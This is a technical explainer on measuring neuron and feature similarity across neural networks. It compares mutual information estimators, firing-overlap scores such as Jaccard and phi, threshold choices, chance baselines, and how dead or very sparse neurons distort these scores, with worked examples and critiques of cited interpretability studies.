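Binning can make an estimate of mutual information too low or too high. Merging nearby values can lose information but never add it. For example, two identical neurons with continuous activations have infinite mutual information, but with 21 bins the estimate cannot exceed log 21, or 3.04 nats.

Random variation pushes the estimate up. For two unrelated neurons, the share of samples in each combination will differ a little from p(a)p(b) by luck, and the formula treats every such difference as dependence. A standard approximation for the average error is

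$$\frac{(m_X - 1)(m_Y - 1)}{2N}$$

where $m_X$ and $m_Y$ are the numbers of bins and N is the number of samples. With 21 bins on each side and 60,000 samples, this is 400/120,000, or about 0.003 nats. That is small, equivalent to a Gaussian correlation of 0.08. With only 1,000 samples it would be roughly 0.2 nats, equivalent to a correlation of 0.57, and unrelated neurons would look strongly related.

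The bias also inflates mutual information slightly more for neurons that fire often than for neurons that fire rarely. If a ReLU neuron is silent on 40% of samples, the special bin takes in the lowest eight percentile bins, leaving 13 bins instead of 21. The bias for two such neurons is only about 0.001 nats.

If a neuron is silent on more than 95% of inputs, all the boundaries between percentile bins, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, are zero. Every silent sample goes into the special bin, and every positive value, weak or strong, goes into the single bin above it. The estimate therefore depends only on whether the neuron fired. This is a deduction from the bins that Li and colleagues describe, and it would not hold if their code calculated the percentiles from positive activations alone. If it holds, mutual information measured this way can't detect a curved relation between the *strengths*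 of two sparse neurons.

A coarse estimate can also make mutual information look redundant. Kraskov and colleagues describe an analysis of gene activity in which mutual information followed correlation so closely that it added hardly anything. They attributed this to the estimator, which had blurred each data point over a third to a half of the width of the whole distribution, leaving little but the linear trend to detect.

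### Estimating it from nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoid fixed bins. Plot each input as a point, with neuron X's activation on one axis and neuron Y's on the other. For each point, draw a square around it that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, with k usually between 2 and 4. Then count the points whose X value lies within the same distance, $n_X$, and the points whose Y value does, $n_Y$. If the neurons were independent, the square should contain about $n_X n_Y / N$ points. If it contains more, the two activations go together in that region. The estimate averages the logarithm of this ratio over all points, with a correction for small counts:

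$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_X + 1) + \psi(n_Y + 1) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean the average over all points, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 points, k is 3, and one point has $n_X = 50$ and $n_Y = 40$. If the two variables were independent, we would expect two neighbours in the square, but there are three. The plain logarithm of 3/2 is 0.41, and the corrected contribution is 0.21.

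The squares shrink where there are many points, so the resolution adapts to the data. In simulations, the estimates averaged zero for independent variables, whatever their distributions. Kraskov and colleagues conjectured that this holds in general but had no proof. Histogram estimates need a separate correction to average zero for independent variables.

No estimator of mutual information works well for every distribution, and Holmes and Nemenman note in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data* (2019) that this can be proved. They add error bars and a check for bias to the nearest-neighbour method. Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators in 2026 and found that none was best in every case. When each variable had few dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than estimators that train a neural network to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and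 they needed far less computing. Each neuron in a pair has only one dimension, so there is little reason to use the neural-network estimators here.

### Activations with a spike at zero

The nearest-neighbour formula assumes that no two samples have exactly the same value, which is false for ReLU neurons. If both neurons are silent on an input, its nearest neighbours are other inputs on which both are silent, at distance zero. No distance is less than zero, so $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are both 0. With 60,000 samples and k = 3, each such input would contribute 13 nats, although the true contribution is usually close to zero.

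The simplest fix is to break the ties by adding random noise of around 10⁻¹⁰ to every activation. Kraskov and colleagues found that this worked in all their cases. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) changes the estimator instead. When the k-th neighbour is at distance zero, the new estimator replaces k with the number of exact ties and counts values at the same distance as well as closer ones. Otherwise it works much as before.

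Suppose each neuron is silent on 57,000 of 60,000 samples, and both are silent on 56,000. Each jointly silent sample then contributes about log(56,000 × 60,000 / 57,000²), or 0.03 nats, the same as in a histogram estimate. The method still uses the finer nearest-neighbour estimate for samples on which both neurons fire, so it handles the spike at zero without reducing every positive activation to "fired".

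Gao and colleagues' method also avoids calculating separate entropies, which don't exist in the usual sense for a variable that has a spike at one value and is continuous elsewhere, even though the mutual information of two such variables can still be well defined. They proved that their estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided k also grows, but more slowly. In a test that mixed correlated Gaussian data with a few repeated points, theirs was the only method whose error fell with more data. It also beat the alternatives when they replaced 15% of one variable's values with zeros. These tests did not include neural activations, and many neurons are silent far more than 15% of the time.

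### The cost for millions of pairs

The GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared have about 9.7 billion neuron pairs. With 60,000 samples, a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second could calculate all the correlations in about 12 seconds. Histograms can use the same fast matrix multiplication. Each neuron gets 21 columns, one per bin, with a 1 for each sample whose activation falls into that bin and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying the columns of two neurons gives all 441 counts in their joint histogram. This takes 441 times as long as correlation, or about an hour and a half.

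One multiplication can't find the nearest neighbours for all pairs of neurons, because each pair has its own set of distances. Comparing every sample with every other takes 3.6 billion comparisons per pair at this sample size. The fastest search that Kraskov and colleagues describe sorts the points into a grid, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. Even if that search took only a tenth of a second per pair, one million pairs would take one processor core 28 hours, and 9.7 billion would take it about 30 years.

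A practical compromise is to use histograms to choose a hundred candidates for each neuron and run the slower estimator only on those. That leaves about 10 million pairs, which would take 100 cores less than three hours. Choosing the candidates by correlation would be even faster, but it would discard pairs that mutual information would detect, such as the neuron and its square.

### The entropy ceiling

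Two neurons can't share more information than the less uncertain of the two has. For neurons that fire rarely, this ceiling is very low. The table shows how much information two *identical* neurons share if we record only whether they fire:

| Firing rate | Shared information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 |
| 0.01% | 0.0010 |

Two identical neurons that fire on 0.1% of inputs have a mutual information of only about 0.008 nats. Two neurons that each fire on half of the inputs have the same mutual information when their phi coefficient, the Pearson correlation of their fired/not-fired values, is about 0.13. These neurons agree on 56% of inputs, compared with 50% by chance. Mutual information doesn't distinguish this weak relation from a perfect match between neurons that rarely fire.

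Recording activation strengths, rather than only whether each neuron fires, hardly raises the maximum measurable mutual information in practice. Two identical neurons with continuous activations share unlimited information in theory, but this can't be measured from a finite sample. With 60,000 samples, a neuron that fires on 0.1% of inputs fires 60 times. The method of Gao and colleagues with k = 3 would give about 0.010 nats for that neuron and its copy, compared with 0.008 nats when only firing is recorded.

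Mutual information has a low ceiling for neurons that rarely fire, so any fixed threshold is misleading and totals mostly reflect the neurons that fire often. A thousand perfect pairs of neurons that fire 0.1% of the time contribute 7.9 nats to a total, about as much as eleven perfect pairs that fire half the time. A network could lose nearly all its counterparts for rare features with little effect on its total.

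Maximising total mutual information never requires giving up a rare match between *exact* copies for small gains elsewhere. Suppose neuron R has an exact copy in the other network, but the assignment pairs R with some neuron B and the copy with some neuron A. The sum of A's and B's mutual information with R exceeds R's entropy by at most the mutual information between A and B. Pairing R with its copy contributes R's full entropy, and pairing A with B contributes their mutual information, so the new total is at least as high.

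Near-copies don't have this protection. A constructed example has 10,000 inputs. A1 and B1 are rare neurons that each fire on 10 inputs, 5 of them in common. A2 and B2 each fire on 200 inputs. A2 fires whenever B1 does, and B2 fires whenever A1 does, but A2 and B2 have only 5 inputs in common, about as many as expected by chance.

| Assignment | Total information (nats) | Total phi | Total normalised information |
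|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 and A2–B2 | 0.0029 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| A1–B2 and A2–B1 | 0.0079 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Phi pairs the two rare neurons with each other, whereas total information pairs each with a neuron that fires 20 times as often. Total information doesn't penalise a partner for firing on many other inputs, as long as the partner is informative about the rare neuron.

The last column divides each pair's mutual information by the geometric mean of the two neurons' entropies, $\sqrt{H(X)\,H(Y)}$, which puts the score between 0 and 1. Identical neurons score 1 however rarely they fire, while the neurons that fire half the time and have a phi of 0.13 score only 0.01. The division also lowers the scores of a broadly active neuron because of its extra entropy, so A1 stays paired with B1.

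Dividing mutual information by the smaller of the two entropies instead would also give identical neurons a score of 1, but it would give A1–B2 and A2–B1 about 0.50 each, so the rare neurons would again not be paired with each other. Another common way to rescale mutual information is to invert the Gaussian formula to get the correlation that would produce the same value. This doesn't remove the ceiling, since two identical neurons with a firing rate of 0.1% would score 0.13.

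Normalising also has drawbacks. It needs discrete entropies, so continuous activations must first be binned. Neurons that always do the opposite of each other still get a perfect score. Dividing by a tiny entropy inflates the score when neurons fire together by chance. If two unrelated neurons each fire 6 times in 60,000 samples and fire together once, their normalised score is 0.11. This would happen in about 600 of every million such pairs.

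## How is firing overlap measured?

Firing overlap measures how often two neurons fire on the same inputs, regardless of how strongly they respond. Computing it takes only a firing threshold and some counting, without estimating a joint distribution. For example, two neurons with activations (0, 1, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 0, 1) on the same four inputs overlap perfectly, because both fire only on the second and fourth inputs.

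### Four counts and six scores

Suppose neuron A fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, neuron B fires on 400, and B fires whenever A does. Each input belongs to one of four cells:

| | B fires | B is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fires** | a = 100 | b = 0 | 100 |
| **A is silent** | c = 300 | d = 9,600 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 400 | 9,600 | n = 10,000 |

Six common scores combine these counts in different ways:

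| Score | Formula | A and B | Counts joint silence (d)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | a / (a + b + c) | 0.25 | No |
| Dice score | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.40 | No |
| Ochiai coefficient | a / √((a + b)(a + c)) | 0.50 | No |
| Overlap coefficient | a / min(a + b, a + c) | 1.00 | No |
| Simple matching coefficient | (a + d) / n | 0.97 | Yes |
| Phi coefficient | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.49 | Yes |

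The four scores that leave out d all divide the number of inputs on which both neurons fire by a different quantity. Jaccard divides it by the number of inputs on which at least one fires, Dice by the average of the two neurons' firing counts, Ochiai by their geometric mean, and the overlap coefficient by the smaller of them. The scores are therefore always ordered Jaccard ≤ Dice ≤ Ochiai ≤ overlap coefficient.

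Li, Li and Yu (2022), in *Searching Similarity Measure for Binarized Neural Networks*, write Jaccard and Dice as a single formula, a / (a + w(b + c)), where the weight w is 1 for Jaccard and ½ for Dice. The weight doesn't affect how pairs rank, so both scores give every neuron the same best partner.

The overlap coefficient is 1 whenever one neuron fires only on inputs where the other also fires. This makes it useful for finding a neuron that covers part of another's role, but a high value is weak evidence that two neurons are the same. For example, a neuron that fires on every input has a coefficient of 1 with every other neuron that fires at all.

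Simple matching has the opposite problem, because sparse neurons are silent on most inputs. A and B score 0.97. If neuron C fires on 100 inputs and never together with A, it agrees with A on 9,800 inputs and scores 0.98. A dead neuron scores 0.99. Best-partner pairing by simple matching would therefore match A with either C or the dead neuron before B.

Phi also uses d, but only to calculate the overlap expected by chance. Its numerator, ad − bc, equals n times the actual joint count minus the count expected if the neurons were independent, or n × (actual − expected). A and B would fire together on 4 inputs by chance, but they do so on 100. Adding 90,000 inputs on which both are silent raises simple matching to 0.997, but raises phi only from 0.49 to 0.50. The other four scores stay the same.

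### When does a neuron count as firing?

Zero is the natural threshold for ReLU neurons because a neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, and rescaling a neuron never changes which of its activations are above zero. With any other fixed threshold, rescaling can change the firing rate.

GELU has no natural boundary between firing and not firing. A weighted sum of −0.75 gives an activation of −0.17, and a sum of 0.1 gives 0.05. With a threshold of zero, only the second counts as firing, although the first has about three times as much effect on the next layer.

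The sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, so one neuron may have activations (3, −2, 0, 1) and its counterpart (−3, 2, 0, −1). If a neuron counts as firing when its activation is above zero, the two never fire together and their Jaccard index is 0. Applying a small threshold to the absolute values raises the index to 1, but it also treats a neuron's positive and negative responses as the same event, even if they have different meanings.

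Another option is to set each neuron's threshold so that it fires on its top few percent of inputs, which makes both neurons fire equally often. If they share a fraction s of their firing inputs, Dice, Ochiai and the overlap coefficient all equal s, and Jaccard equals s / (2 − s). *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure* (Egghe and Leydesdorff, 2009) gives the same relations for any two vectors of equal length. Phi and simple matching also increase with s, so the best partners are the same under all six scores.

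The choice of threshold can completely change the result for A and B. Suppose they are ReLU neurons and we count only the top 1% of activations. A still fires on the same 100 inputs, but B keeps only the strongest 100 of its 400 responses, and the scores depend on which ones those are:

| Threshold for B | Both fire | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
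| Top 1%, B strongest on A's inputs | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 1%, B's strength unrelated to A | 25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top 1%, B weakest on A's inputs | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

A percentage threshold therefore makes the comparison depend on response strength again. It also hides that B responds to four times as many inputs as A. And it can fail for sparse ReLU neurons. With a top 4% threshold, A would have only 100 positive activations to fill 400 places, and the rest would have to come from thousands of tied zeros.

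### Why phi can't reach 1 when firing rates differ

Suppose one neuron fires on a share p of inputs and the other on a larger share q. They can fire together on at most a share p, which happens when the second neuron fires whenever the first does. Putting that into the formula for phi gives its highest possible value:

$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{p - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

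The maximum phi is 0.49 for firing rates of 1% and 4%, so A and B already have the highest phi possible at their rates. The maximum is 0.70 for rates of 1% and 2%, and 0.30 for 1% and 10%. It is 1 only if the two rates are equal.

Dividing phi by its ceiling would give A and B a score of 1. But every pair in which one neuron fires on all the inputs that the other fires on would also score 1, as with the overlap coefficient. If we want to know whether two neurons are the same, a difference in firing rate is evidence that they are not, so the ceiling is a reasonable penalty.

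The Jaccard index also has a stricter ceiling, p/q. If network A has one neuron for a feature and network B splits that feature evenly among four neurons that never fire together, each of the four has a Jaccard index of only 0.25 with the neuron in A.

### Chance overlap depends on firing rates

Phi averages about zero for independent neurons, but Jaccard doesn't. Independent neurons with firing rates p and q fire together on a share pq of inputs, and at least one fires on a share p + q − pq. Their Jaccard index is therefore about

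$$J_0 = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

If both rates are p, this simplifies to p / (2 − p):

| Firing rate of both neurons | Jaccard index by chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.005 |

A Jaccard index of 0.33 is therefore no evidence of a match between two neurons that each fire on half of all inputs. If each neuron fires on only 1% of inputs, the same index means they share half of their firing inputs, 50 times as many as expected by chance.

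This makes fixed cut-offs hard to interpret. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats around 1,700 features from the image model CLIP as possibly redundant because they have a Jaccard index above 0.5. If two features fire equally often, an index of 0.5 means they share two thirds of their firing inputs. That is far above chance for rare features but only moderately above chance for features that fire half the time. Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether two species live in the same places, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proposes testing the index against what would be expected if the species were distributed independently.

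Firing rates also depend on what counts as one input. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the six scores, leaving out Ochiai, on about 16,000 of the rarely active features in a sparse autoencoder. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the language model Gemma 2 2B and counted a feature as firing if its activation exceeded 1. They counted two features as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A feature for opening brackets and one for closing brackets could therefore overlap strongly without ever firing on the same token.

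They then used each score to group features that tend to fire together, and checked whether the features in each group also lay close together in the model's activation space. All five scores produced a group for code and mathematics, but the groups based on phi matched the geometry best.

Chance overlap may be part of the reason, since phi subtracts it and Jaccard and Dice don't. About 41 features were active on an average token. If two unrelated features fired at random at that average rate, each would fire in about 48% of blocks, and their Jaccard index would be about 0.32. The real figures are probably lower, because the threshold of 1 removes weak activations and features tend to recur within a document. The study compared features within one model, so it doesn't show that phi is best for finding counterparts across networks.

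### Could a Jaccard index of 0.4 be chance?

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) used the Jaccard index to compare two small language models, Pythia-70m and Mamba-130m. Pythia is a transformer, which has direct access to all earlier tokens in its input, while Mamba compresses them into a state of fixed size. The question was whether this bottleneck leads Mamba to learn different features.

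One study compared Mamba and Pythia by running both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, split the same way for each, and extracting features from a middle layer with sparse autoencoders. A feature counted as firing if its activation was above zero. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, the study looked for the best partner among Pythia's 32,768. These best-partner scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. All but three features scored above 0.35, which the study called "aligned", and it concluded that the two designs lead to nearly the same features.

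Whether these scores are high depends on the firing rates, which Nagaraj and colleagues do not report. They chose the cut-off of 0.35 from the observed scores and acknowledge that they had no established baseline.

If the features fire on about 1% of tokens, a score of 0.35 is roughly 70 times the score expected by chance. But two unrelated features that each fire on 52% of tokens also score 0.35, and at 58% they score 0.41. The score expected by chance cannot exceed the lower of the two firing rates, so chance alone could produce a score of 0.35 only if both features fired on at least 35% of tokens.

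Most Mamba features may fire on about 40% of tokens, although rates that high seem unlikely because sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features that fire rarely. The scores fall in a suspiciously narrow range, with 12,285 features between 0.35 and 0.41. No feature has a close match, not even one for something as simple as a punctuation mark. High firing rates would produce this pattern if Pythia also had a feature that fired almost always, because a feature's Jaccard index with a partner that always fires is its own firing rate.

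Feature splitting is another possible explanation. If Pythia's larger dictionary divided each Mamba feature among two or three of its own, the best scores would be around 0.33 to 0.5. But it would be surprising if nearly every feature split so evenly.

The features that Nagaraj and colleagues describe are not enough to settle the question, because the descriptions are based on each feature's strongest activations. One of the three low-scoring features, for example, seems to respond only to the "External links" headings of Wikipedia articles, but a feature that also fires weakly on 40% of tokens could have the same strongest examples.

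The conclusion that the models are broadly similar may still be right. Nagaraj and colleagues mention a separate comparison of Mamba and Pythia that used Pearson correlation and also found broad similarity. But their own scores can't count as evidence for it until we know either the firing rates or how high the best-partner scores would be if one model's tokens were shuffled.

### Jaccard distance in one-to-one assignment

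The Jaccard distance is one minus the Jaccard index. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, uses it to compare ReLU layers. The method removes dead neurons and neurons that always fire, keeps one neuron from each group that fires on exactly the same inputs, and then finds the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance.

Jaccard distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two neurons is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Breaking up an exact match therefore never lowers the total distance across pairs. Suppose A1 and B1 fire on the same inputs. The distance between them is zero, so the distance from A2 to B2 is at most the distance from A2 to B1 plus the distance from A1 to B2.

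Dice doesn't have this protection. In a constructed example, A1 and B1 fire on the same 20 inputs. A2 and B2 each fire on 12 of those inputs and together cover all 20, so they share four of them. They also both fire on one input outside the 20, which gives them five inputs in common.

| Assignment | Total Jaccard | Total Dice |
|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 and A2–B2 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| A1–B2 and A2–B1 | 1.14 | 1.45 |

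Jaccard keeps the exact copies together, whereas Dice separates them, even though the two scores always agree on each neuron's best partner.

Kutomanov tested the method on two networks with 32 hidden neurons each. Both had learned to tell whether a point in a square lies inside an ellipse, with about 99% accuracy. On 16,000 points, half of the assigned pairs had a distance below 0.1, but two pairs had distances above 0.8. Kutomanov gives an average of 0.156, although the 32 distances listed in the paper average 0.183.

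These numbers should also be compared with results from untrained networks, which Kutomanov did not test. Each neuron fires on one side of a straight line through the square. For two lines through the middle of a circle, a Jaccard distance of 0.156 corresponds to an angle of about 15°. With only 32 neurons and two dimensions, lines this close are easy to find, so even untrained networks might have a fairly low average distance.

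To save memory, the method can estimate the Jaccard index with a technique called MinHash:

1. Put all the inputs in a random order.
2. For each neuron, record the first input in that order on which it fires.
3. Check whether two neurons have the same record.
4. Repeat with new random orders. The share of orders in which the records agree is the estimate.

This works because, among the inputs on which at least one of the neurons fires, each is equally likely to come first. The records agree only if both neurons fire on that first input, so the probability that they agree is exactly the Jaccard index. With 512 random orders, the average error in Kutomanov's test was 0.014, and 28 of the 32 neurons kept the same partner.

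The space saved depends on the size of the probe dataset. At four bytes per record, 512 records take up about as much space as the 16,000 fired/not-fired values they replace. With 2 million inputs, the same 512 records would take up less than 1% as much space as the values.

Speed is a weaker reason to use MinHash, because exact joint counts, like correlations, need only one matrix multiplication. For 2,048 neurons and 2 million inputs, this takes about 8 trillion operations, or well under a second at 10¹⁴ operations per second, although Kutomanov calls exact comparison impractical at this size because of the number of operations. Nagaraj and colleagues computed exact scores for about 400 million pairs of features over 10 million tokens, processing Pythia's features in groups of 512 to fit them into memory.

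### How firing overlap relates to correlation

Firing overlap and Pearson correlation are more closely related than their formulas suggest. The link between them is the uncentred cosine, which is the Pearson formula without the subtraction of the means:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Suppose no activation is negative and the firing threshold is zero. Only inputs on which both neurons fire then add anything to the numerator. If we write each sum as a count times an average, the cosine becomes a product of two factors:

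$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)}} \times \frac{\langle xy\rangle_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{\langle x^2\rangle_{A}\,\langle y^2\rangle_{B}}}$$

The angle brackets mean averages over the inputs on which both neurons fire, those on which A fires, or those on which B fires. The left factor is the Ochiai coefficient, and the right factor measures agreement in firing strength. If each neuron's strength is constant whenever it fires, the right factor is 1 and the cosine equals the Ochiai coefficient.

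The right factor can also exceed 1 if the neurons fire most strongly on the inputs they share. Neurons A and B from the start of this section have an Ochiai coefficient of 0.50. Suppose A always fires with strength 1, and B fires with strength 3 on the inputs it shares with A and with strength 1 on the other 300. The right factor is then 1.73 and the cosine is 0.87. If B instead fires with strength 1 on the shared inputs and 3 on the others, the right factor is 0.38 and the cosine is 0.19.

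Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use this cosine to compare features of sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds. They show that when a feature splits, evenly or not, into parts that never fire together, its cosine with each part is the square root of that part's share of the summed squared activations. An even split therefore lowers the cosine less than it lowers the Jaccard index.

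Firing overlap matters because it limits how similar two features' effects can be. If the model's output depends linearly on the layer, the effects of removing each feature can be no more similar than the features' activations, as measured by cosine similarity. Two features that rarely fire together therefore can't have the same effect on every input, even if they push the model in the same direction when they do fire.

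Pearson correlation differs from the cosine only because it subtracts the means. For each neuron, divide the mean activation by the square root of the mean squared activation, and call the results u and v. The formula that Egghe and Leydesdorff derived can then be written as

$$r = \frac{\cos(x,y) - uv}{\sqrt{(1-u^2)(1-v^2)}}$$

When activations are recorded only as 0 or 1, u² is the firing rate, the cosine is the Ochiai coefficient, and r is the phi coefficient. For A and B, r is (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.975, or 0.49, as before.

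When activations vary in strength, u² is at most the firing rate. If two neurons each fire on no more than 1% of inputs, uv is at most 0.01, so the correlation differs from the cosine by no more than about 0.01. In the example where B fires with strength 3 on the shared inputs, the correlation and the cosine are both 0.87. For neurons that rarely fire, Pearson correlation is therefore close to Ochiai overlap multiplied by agreement in strength, and inputs on which neither neuron fires hardly affect it.

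The difference between cosine and correlation grows as neurons fire more often. Egghe and Leydesdorff tested their formula on citation data for scholars who were each cited in 6% to 23% of 279 papers. At those rates, a cosine of 0.5 can correspond to a correlation from 0.36 to 0.46. The formula also explains why the two ReLU neurons from the last section, which split one direction by sign, have a correlation of −0.47. Their cosine is 0 and u² and v² are both 0.32, so the formula gives −0.32 / 0.68.

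## What do sparse, heavy-tailed and dead activations do to each measure?

Every score in the last three sections compares how two neurons vary across the probe dataset. A dead neuron doesn't vary at all, so its scores can depend more on a software default than on the neuron's behavior. A very sparse neuron varies on only a handful of inputs, and a heavy-tailed one gets most of its variance from a few extreme values, so a few unusual inputs can affect their scores more than the rest of the dataset does.

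### Dead neurons and 0/0

Several of the formulas divide zero by zero when a neuron never fires:

| Score | Dead neuron and live neuron | Two dead neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman, phi | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Jaccard, Dice | 0 | 0/0 |
| Ochiai, overlap coefficient | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Simple matching | 1 − live neuron's firing rate | 1 |

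If a neuron is dead, meaning it doesn't fire on any input, its standard deviation is zero, so its Pearson correlation with any other neuron is undefined. Jaccard similarity is undefined only if both neurons are dead.

Computers represent 0/0 as NaN ("not a number"). In some numerical libraries, searching a row for its largest value returns the position of a NaN if there is one, so best-partner pairing would match every live neuron with a dead one. To avoid this, researchers have to replace the NaNs with numbers or remove the dead neurons.

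The number substituted for a dead neuron's undefined correlations can change a one-to-one assignment. In this constructed example, each network has two live neurons and one dead one (A3 and B3). The correlations between live neurons are 0.8 for A1–B1, 0.7 for A2–B2, 0.1 for A1–B2 and 0.2 for A2–B1.

| Value used for 0/0 | Best assignment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | 1.5 |
| 1 for two dead neurons, 0 for dead and live | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | 2.5 |
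| 1 in every case | A1–B1, A2–B3, A3–B2 | 2.8 |
| None (dead neurons removed) | A1–B1, A2–B2 | 1.5 |

Using 1 in every case separates A2 and B2, because each scores higher with a dead neuron than with its real counterpart. Using 0 can't separate them as long as they are positively correlated. If the assignment paired both with dead neurons, pairing them with each other instead would raise the total. If their correlation is negative, the assignment will pair them with dead neurons, but this loses no real match.

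The convention for scoring dead neurons affects the average score even when the assignment is correct. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons each have 70 dead neurons, and the 30 live pairs have an average correlation of 0.6. Counting each dead pair as 0 gives an average of 0.18, counting it as 1 gives 0.88, and removing the dead neurons gives 0.6.

Removing dead neurons gives the most meaningful average, but it can hide a difference between the networks. If B has 70 dead neurons and A has none, only 30 of A's 100 neurons can have a partner, yet those 30 pairs may score well. The best approach is therefore to report the number of dead neurons in each network next to the average for the live ones.

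### How many neurons are dead?

Voita and colleagues (2023) found that all the dead neurons in the OPT models they studied were in the first half of the network. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. The layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the live ones fired most rarely. The 350-million-parameter version, which normalises activations after each block rather than before it as the others do, had no dead neurons.

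OPT uses ReLU, but most recent language models do not. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design and gives Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. SwiGLU's gate uses SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies a weighted sum z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and is exactly zero only at z = 0. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and more in the early layers of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2. It suggests SiLU as the reason for the low counts.

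A gated neuron can still be effectively dead. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little to performance. Pearson correlation is well defined even for a neuron whose activations range only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and it gives that neuron as much weight as any other. A threshold on activation size alone won't reliably identify such neurons, because the scale of activations is arbitrary. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector removes this dependence on scale and gives the size of the neuron's contribution to the next layer.

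Some recent models use ReLU or squared ReLU to save computation. *BitSparse* found that the share of activations that were zero in one such small model rose from about 50% to 82% during training. This average doesn't show how many neurons are dead, because every neuron might fire on 18% of tokens, or 18% of the neurons might always fire while the rest are dead.

Cetin and colleagues found that more than 30% of neurons were dead in their very sparse models at the penalty they recommend, with no clear effect on performance. They counted a neuron as dead if it did not fire during one training step, which covers just over a million tokens. A neuron that fires at random on one token in a million would count as dead in about a third of steps.

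Features of sparse autoencoders can be dead too. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders of the same design on language, vision, protein and genomic models. The share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%, and high rates coincided with extreme activations in particular dimensions of the source model. Autoencoders could be trained without dead features on all of the language models, but on many protein and vision models most features were dead even with the best settings. Anyone who compares features across such models therefore has to decide how to handle similarity scores that come out as 0/0.

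### Neurons that fire only a few times

Two ReLU neurons that each fire once, on the same input, have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, however strong the two responses are. Jaccard, phi and normalised mutual information also equal 1. Only unnormalised mutual information stays low, at about 0.0001 nats, because it cannot exceed either neuron's entropy.

If enough neurons each fire on only one input, some pairs will get perfect scores by chance. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 neurons, and each neuron fires on one of 100,000 inputs, chosen independently at random. There are a million pairs, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of firing on the same input, so about ten pairs will score a perfect 1. Requiring the neurons to be mutual nearest neighbours will remove few of these matches, since no other partner can score higher.

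Real neurons don't fire on inputs at random. If these single firings fall on the same 1,000 unusual inputs, such as garbled text, the expected number of perfect pairs rises to 1,000. Requiring each neuron to fire twice removes nearly all perfect scores when firings are random, but about 40 of the million pairs would still share one of their two inputs and have a phi coefficient of 0.5.

We can derive a more useful minimum from the standard error of the overlap. Suppose neuron A fires on m inputs of the probe dataset, and in the long run neuron B fires on a share s of the inputs on which A fires. The share we measure then has a standard error of

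$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{m}}$$

The standard error of s is largest when s is one half. Keeping it at or below 0.05 then requires at least 100 firings of A, while 25 are enough for 0.1. If both neurons fire equally often and rarely, phi is almost equal to s, so it requires the same number of firings. The Jaccard index is then s / (2 − s), and its standard error is at most about 0.06 at 100 firings.

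We should use the upper bound here instead of the measured share. If A fires once and B fires with it, the measured share is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, but we would see this result 5% of the time even if s were only 0.05. By the same standard, a perfect overlap on 10 inputs rules out values of s below 0.74, and one on 100 inputs rules out values below 0.97.

The formula also assumes that firings are independent. A neuron that responds to Canadian places might fire 100 times in one article, which is much weaker evidence than 100 firings in different articles, so for text it is safer to count documents than firings.

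If a neuron must fire at least 100 times to be studied, the number of tokens determines how rarely it can fire. With the 5 million tokens that *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* used, it must fire on at least one token in 50,000. With the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, one in a million is enough.

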